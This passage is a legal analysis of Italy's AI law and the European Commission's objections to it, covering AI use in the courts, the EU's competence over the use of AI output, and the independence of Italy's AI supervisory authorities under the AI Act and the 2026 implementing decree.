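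The evidence for the Commission's influence is better here than for the other two rules. In November 2024 the Justice Committee had warned against ruling out AI in advance, but it did not ask the Senate to drop the list. It wanted the Ministry of Justice to certify and monitor AI in the courts, with possible penalties for using uncertified systems. When the rapporteurs proposed their new Article 14 in amendment 14.100, the committee told the lead committees on 19 March 2025 that they needed to restore the original list. The Senate passed the bill the next day without restoring the list. The Commission had asked Italy to allow more uses of AI in the courts and the Justice Committee had opposed this, so the Commission's comments are the most plausible cause of the change, although the rapporteurs may have had their own reasons.

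Under a new limit, any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts needs authorisation from the Ministry of Justice, which must first consult the two national AI authorities. Read literally, this covers transcription programs as well as systems that analyse evidence, so it again restricts AI without regard to risk. It also resembles the certification that the Justice Committee had wanted. The limit applies until the AI Act has been fully implemented, which could take a long time because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027 (Burelli 2026, *Commento all’art. 1*).

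### Can the EU regulate what people do with AI output?

Salvatore Orlando, a legal scholar at Sapienza University of Rome, rejects all three of the Commission's requests. In *Sugli inviti rivolti dalla Commissione europea all'Italia di modificare il d.d.l* (2025), he distinguishes using an AI system, which is the technical activity of running it, from using its output, which is anything people then do with the result. He holds that the EU has no general power to legislate on the use of output. If the Italian rules on doctors, professionals and judges concern the use of output, then in his view the Commission had no basis for asking Italy to change them.

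The distinction goes back to an article on the draft AI Act, Orlando (2022), *Regole di immissione sul mercato e «pratiche di intelligenza artificiale» vietate*. Orlando started from a clause that extended the Act to companies outside the EU if people inside the EU used the output of their systems, and inferred that a ban on using a system does not ban the use of its output. For example, an EU company might hire a foreign firm to run a prohibited system for manipulative marketing and use only the results. Only the foreign firm would breach the AI Act, though the EU company could still breach the EU directive on unfair commercial practices. Orlando therefore accepted that EU law can forbid particular uses of output, and denied only a general power to regulate them.

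The treaties lend this some support, because the EU may act only where they give it power. The AI Act, *Regolamento sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Parlamento europeo e Consiglio dell'Unione europea, 2024), cites as its basis Articles 16 and 114 TFEU, which concern data protection and the internal market. Neither article clearly lets the EU determine how a judge should reason or how a doctor should reach a diagnosis.

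Orlando's argument is weakest where it separates using a system from using its output. A lawyer who asks a tool for a contract and sends the result to a client does both within minutes. The AI Act itself classifies systems by what people will do with the output. For example, a system falls under point 8(a) because it helps a court to apply the law. Article 86 also gives people rights over decisions based on output. The bill's closed list determined which systems a court could run, which is the use of a system even by Orlando's definition. The Commission's request on the courts therefore seems admissible even if Orlando is right about the EU's powers.

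Burelli and Agrati argue that because the Act applies across sectors, national limits for single sectors conflict with it. Neither discusses Orlando's distinction. Their argument holds only if the Act, where it applies to a system, also settles how people may use that system. Burelli concedes that the Act does not regulate use in detail in every sector. Under recital 63, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under national law that is compatible with EU law. The Act's breadth is also no answer to a challenge to the EU's competence, because a regulation cannot enlarge the powers on which it is based.

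The Commission's choice of which rules to object to suggests a position between the two. According to the Senate's summary, it did not object to the bill's rules that AI may only support officials in public administration, with a human responsible for the decision, and that doctors make the medical decisions. If the Act barred every national rule on the use of AI in a sector, the Commission should have objected to both. It seems to have tolerated rules that put a human in charge and objected to those that ruled out kinds of use or added burdens.

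A test case could come from the professions. If a disciplinary body punished the lawyer in the earlier example for relying too heavily on the drafting tool, the lawyer could argue that the AI Act allows the tool and prevails over Italian law. The Camera dei deputati dossier accepts that the Act prevails, citing the Italian Constitutional Court's *Granital* judgment of 1984. The court hearing the case, perhaps after asking the EU Court of Justice, would then have to decide whether Article 13 of the Italian law restricts the use of an AI system or only what a professional may do with its output.

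## Are Italy's AI authorities as independent as the Commission asked?

Italy has probably done what the Commission asked, though this depends on which authorities the Commission meant. It probably meant only those that supervise AI used in policing, border control, the courts and elections. A decree in force since 23 October 2026 assigns these systems to the Garante, the data protection authority, which meets the AI Act's strict standard of independence. Most other high-risk systems fall to ACN, the cybersecurity agency, whose head the prime minister appoints and can dismiss.

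### Two government agencies

The Commission objected that Italy's rules on labels and definitions covered matters where the AI Act already applied, but the Act cannot work without national rules on supervision. Rabitti and Bassan, two legal scholars who analysed the bill, note that this part of the Act is not self-executing, so each state has to choose its authorities and report them to the Commission. Each state needs at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that assess whether AI systems conform to the Act, and at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects systems and penalises breaches.

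Article 18 of the bill, now Article 20 of the law, made AgID, the digital agency, responsible for notification and ACN, the cybersecurity agency, responsible for surveillance. Both belong to the executive. The prime minister, or a minister acting on the prime minister's behalf, appoints AgID's director-general and sets the agency's direction. The prime minister also appoints ACN's director-general and is in overall charge of cybersecurity policy.

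The bill added a coordination committee inside the prime minister's office. In a July 2024 opinion (printed in the Senato della Repubblica file), the Constitutional Affairs Committee suggested that the bill explain how the new committee would work and perhaps set principles for its dealings with independent authorities. The bill did not change the Garante's existing powers, but it did not make the Garante a market surveillance authority. ACN would have checked whether a facial recognition system used by police complied with the AI Act.

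### What "independent" means in the AI Act

Under Article 70(1) of the AI Act, all national authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". As long as they do, the state may organise supervision as it sees fit. The Act does not specify who must appoint an authority's head or whether a minister may give the authority instructions.

Article 74(8) is much stricter, but it covers only some high-risk systems:

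- biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when used for law enforcement, border management, justice or democratic processes;
- other listed systems for law enforcement;
- listed systems for migration, asylum and border control;
- listed systems for the courts and for influencing elections.

For these, a state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680. That directive, which protects personal data in police work and criminal justice, requires a supervisor to act with complete independence and take no instructions from anyone. The supervisor must also have its own staff, a separate public budget and enough resources. A government may appoint the members, but only through a transparent procedure, and may not remove them merely because it disagrees with them.

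The EU Court of Justice interpreted "complete independence" strictly in cases about earlier data protection rules. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), it held that the mere risk of political influence through state oversight was enough to breach the requirement. In *Commission v Austria* (2012), one of its objections was that the authority's office was part of the Federal Chancellery. An agency whose director the prime minister can dismiss would almost certainly fail this test.

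### Which authorities did the Commission mean?

In the absence of the Commission's own text, the closest paraphrase is in *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), by the civil society groups Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes. According to the paper, the Commission reminded Italy that the national competent authorities must have the level of independence that Directive 2016/680 requires. The groups take this to cover every national AI authority, which would rule out both AgID and ACN.

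The groups had learned of the Commission's answer from the records of the Senate's EU Policies Committee, so their paper is not independent evidence of what the Commission wrote. Their list of conditions that the authorities would have to meet also seems to be partly their own, because it includes effective powers of investigation under Article 47 of the directive, whereas Article 74(8) of the AI Act refers only to Articles 41 to 44.

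The coalition anticipated that someone might conclude the Commission had accepted government agencies, since the directive lets governments appoint the members of a supervisory authority. It replies that the directive clearly concerns bodies shielded from the government's political direction, while Italian agencies exist to carry out that direction. The coalition is right about the directive, and the Court's judgments support its reading. This shows that ACN would fail the directive's standard, but not that the standard applies to everything ACN does.

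The structure of the AI Act suggests that not every authority has to meet the directive's conditions. If they all did, Article 74(8) would have no purpose. Article 74(3) also leaves AI built into products such as machinery, toys or lifts, by default, to the authorities that already check those products' safety, and in Italy those are largely ministries. The EU legislature can hardly have meant to require complete independence from the government while assigning work to parts of it.

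A narrower reading also explains why the Commission objected to the bill. Article 18 of the draft Italy notified put ACN in charge of market surveillance, with no exception for police, border, court or election systems. That conflicted with Article 74(8) of the AI Act, regardless of whether ACN was suited to supervise other systems. A short summary of the objection could easily have left out that it applied only to those four areas.

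The best evidence for the Commission's own view is *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a letter it sent to all member states in June 2025. The letter, signed by Roberto Viola, the director-general responsible for digital policy, asks each state to list its authorities and answer questions about them. It asks the state to show that a body is the data protection authority or meets Articles 41 to 44 of the directive only for the Article 74(8) authority. The questions about notifying authorities concern conflicts of interest, the separation of assessment from decisions, and qualified staff.

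The narrower reading is more likely, though only the Commission's text could settle the point. If the Commission had told Italy in November 2024 that the directive's conditions applied to every AI authority, it would be strange for it to later ask all states about them for only one kind. However, the letter does not mention Italy, the Commission sent it more than seven months after its answer on the bill, and a questionnaire is not a complete statement of the law.

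### A new authority, or an existing one?

The three groups had called for a single new authority before the Commission took a position. They argued that one specialised body would be easier to hold accountable than several with other duties, and that it could combine technical knowledge with expertise in ethics and fundamental rights. They wanted its board to represent different interests in society and the body to be open to public participation. During the Senate's hearings on the government's bill, their wider network instead proposed assigning notification to a new independent body and market surveillance to the existing competition authority.

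Three opposition senators, Basso, Nicita and Sensi, turned much of the proposal into bill 1245, Senato della Repubblica's *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (2024). The new authority would also have covered neurotechnology, because the senators saw the two fields as converging. According to the coalition, the bill set out an appointment procedure designed to exclude the executive and gave the authority control over its own organisation and accounts. Under either reading of the Commission's objection, such a body could have supervised every kind of AI system.

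The Garante offered itself as an alternative. In a March 2024 submission, before the cabinet had adopted the bill, it quoted the rule that became Article 74(8) (Garante Privacy, 2024). It also asked to be the body that approves police use of live facial recognition in public places. The AI Act requires prior approval from a court or an independent administrative authority, and the Garante argued that its independence and its knowledge of data protection law suited it to that role.

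The Garante gave its formal opinion on the bill, *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024), on 2 August 2024, the day Italy notified the bill to the Commission. Its president spoke about the bill before the Chamber of Deputies in May 2025, after the Senate's vote (Stanzione, 2025, *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*).

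Other countries had chosen very different bodies. Villani (2024), in *Il sistema di vigilanza sull'applicazione dell'AI Act*, reports that Spain had created a new agency, the Netherlands had picked its privacy authority and Austria its telecommunications authority. Spain's agency is attached to a government ministry, so being new does not guarantee its independence. If the broad reading were correct, Spain would have much the same problem as Italy.

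The Italian government's reasons for preferring AgID and ACN are poorly documented, and no published reply to the Commission explains the choice. Cost was probably one reason, since both the law and the later decree contain a clause against additional public spending, and a new authority would have needed premises, staff and a board. The two agencies also already had technical staff, but neither point addresses the objection about independence.

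### What Parliament changed

Parliament kept AgID and ACN as the national AI authorities. Article 20 of the final law also makes ACN the single point of contact with the EU and confirms the role of three financial regulators: the Bank of Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance supervisor IVASS. Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, financial supervisors normally oversee high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services.

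All three regulators are independent of the government, and this part of the law did reduce ACN's remit. But it did not address the Commission's concern under either reading of that concern. Article 74(6) gives financial supervisors their role because they already oversee financial firms, and Article 20 still did not name an authority for the systems in Article 74(8).

Although the AI Act applies directly, Italy still had to decide whether to designate the Garante, because Article 74(8) lets states choose between the data protection authority and another body that meets the same conditions. The AI Act's deadline for designating authorities was 2 August 2025, and Italy missed it even for AgID and ACN because it did not adopt its law until September.

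### The 2026 decree

The government made the choice in the decree implementing the law. On 10 June 2026, the cabinet approved a draft that, according to the journalist Federica Meta's *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti* (2026), puts AgID and ACN at the centre of the Italian system. In a companion draft covering liability and police use of AI, the government also used the separate power over unlawful uses that the Commission had questioned.

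The government sent the main draft to Parliament on 3 July and asked for urgent treatment, although it did not yet have the opinions of the Garante, AgID or ACN. According to the explanatory report in the Italian Senate's file, ACN is the general market surveillance authority, the financial regulators keep responsibility for their sector, and the Garante supervises the systems in Article 74(8). This division applies to some typical high-risk systems as follows.

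| Use of AI | Supervisor | Independent of the government? |
|---|---|---|
| Police search for a suspect by facial recognition | Garante | Yes |
| Border officials assess the risk posed by a traveller | Garante | Yes |
| A court compares witness statements | Garante | Yes |
| A bank scores a loan applicant | Bank of Italy | Yes |
| An insurer prices a life insurance policy | IVASS | Yes |
| An employer ranks job applications | ACN | No |
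| A public body decides who receives a welfare benefit | ACN | No |

CONSOB is missing from the table because the AI Act's current list of high-risk systems seems to include nothing for it to supervise. The report assigns credit scoring to the Bank of Italy and the pricing of life and health insurance to IVASS, and the list contains no other financial uses.

The cabinet gave the decree its final approval on 4 August (Italpress, *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA*, 2026). It appeared in the official gazette on 8 October as Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, a legal commentary published in November, confirms that the final version keeps the same division of authorities. It roughly summarises the Garante's field as biometrics, emotion recognition and justice, but biometric systems come under the Garante only when they serve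 law enforcement, border management, justice or democratic processes. ACN is therefore responsible if a shop uses cameras to read customers' emotions.

The law requires the Ministry of Justice to consult AgID and ACN before the ordinary courts use AI. Under the new arrangement, however, the market surveillance authority for a program that compares testimony is the Garante, which this rule does not require the ministry to consult.

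### Can the Garante do the job?

The Garante clearly satisfies Article 74(8). Parliament elects its members, and it already supervises data protection in policing under the directive. In *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), its opinion of 14 July on the draft decree, it accepted the new role and found the draft broadly consistent with the AI Act. It attached four conditions:

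- The Garante should be able to issue guidelines in its own field, as AgID, ACN and the financial regulators can.
- Its penalty proceedings should follow the data protection code, including the code's rule on where the money from fines goes.
- The decree should settle who is liable for the Garante's conformity assessments. For certain biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the Garante may have to assess the system before use as well as supervise it afterwards.
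- The Garante should take part in the national testing environment for new AI systems whenever a project processes personal data, as the AI Act requires.

It is unclear whether the final decree meets these conditions. Most of them concern the Garante's equality with the other authorities more than its freedom from the government. Funding is the more serious problem. The Garante described its funding as insufficient for its many tasks, including the new ones, and wanted the decree's clause against extra spending to be part of a wider revision of its budget. Adequate resources are one of the directive's conditions for independence. An authority without enough staff may be unable to inspect a police database, even if no minister can instruct it.

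On the narrower reading, Italy has formally complied, about fourteen months after the AI Act's deadline, but still has to provide the means. The Commission's objection may have contributed, but other explanations are at least as strong. The Garante had pointed to the rule eight months before the Commission answered, and the AI Act would have required a designation even without the objection. Parliament had known of the objection for ten months when it adopted the law, yet it did not name the Garante. The explanatory report bases the Garante's role on Article 74(8) itself.

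### Is ACN independent enough for the rest?

If the Commission meant every AI authority, Italy disregarded the objection. The decree gave ACN the power to inspect and impose sanctions without changing who appoints or directs it, and AgID remains the notifying authority.

Even on the narrower reading, both agencies must satisfy Article 70(1), which requires them to exercise their powers "independently". The civil society coalition argues that this word already excludes any body under the government's political direction. The wording partly supports this view, but EU law usually states such a requirement explicitly. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires the national coordinators for online platforms to act with complete independence and forbids them to take instructions. Article 70(1) does not repeat those words, so a government agency can probably qualify if it decides individual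 cases without interference.

That condition will be hardest to meet where the government itself uses AI. If a public body wrongly refused disability benefits because of a faulty high-risk system, ACN would have to investigate another part of the state, perhaps when the prime minister who appointed its director wanted the matter kept quiet. A rule against giving ACN instructions in individual cases would help. Garante Privacy, whose account of the draft concentrates on data protection, mentions no such rule, but it did not object to ACN's role.

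AgID faces a different risk. The law makes it responsible for both promoting AI and approving the organisations that assess AI systems, so it could be tempted to approve them too readily. The questions in the Commission's 2025 letter about conflicts of interest and the separation of assessment from decisions concern this kind of problem. Internal rules can resolve it without a new authority.
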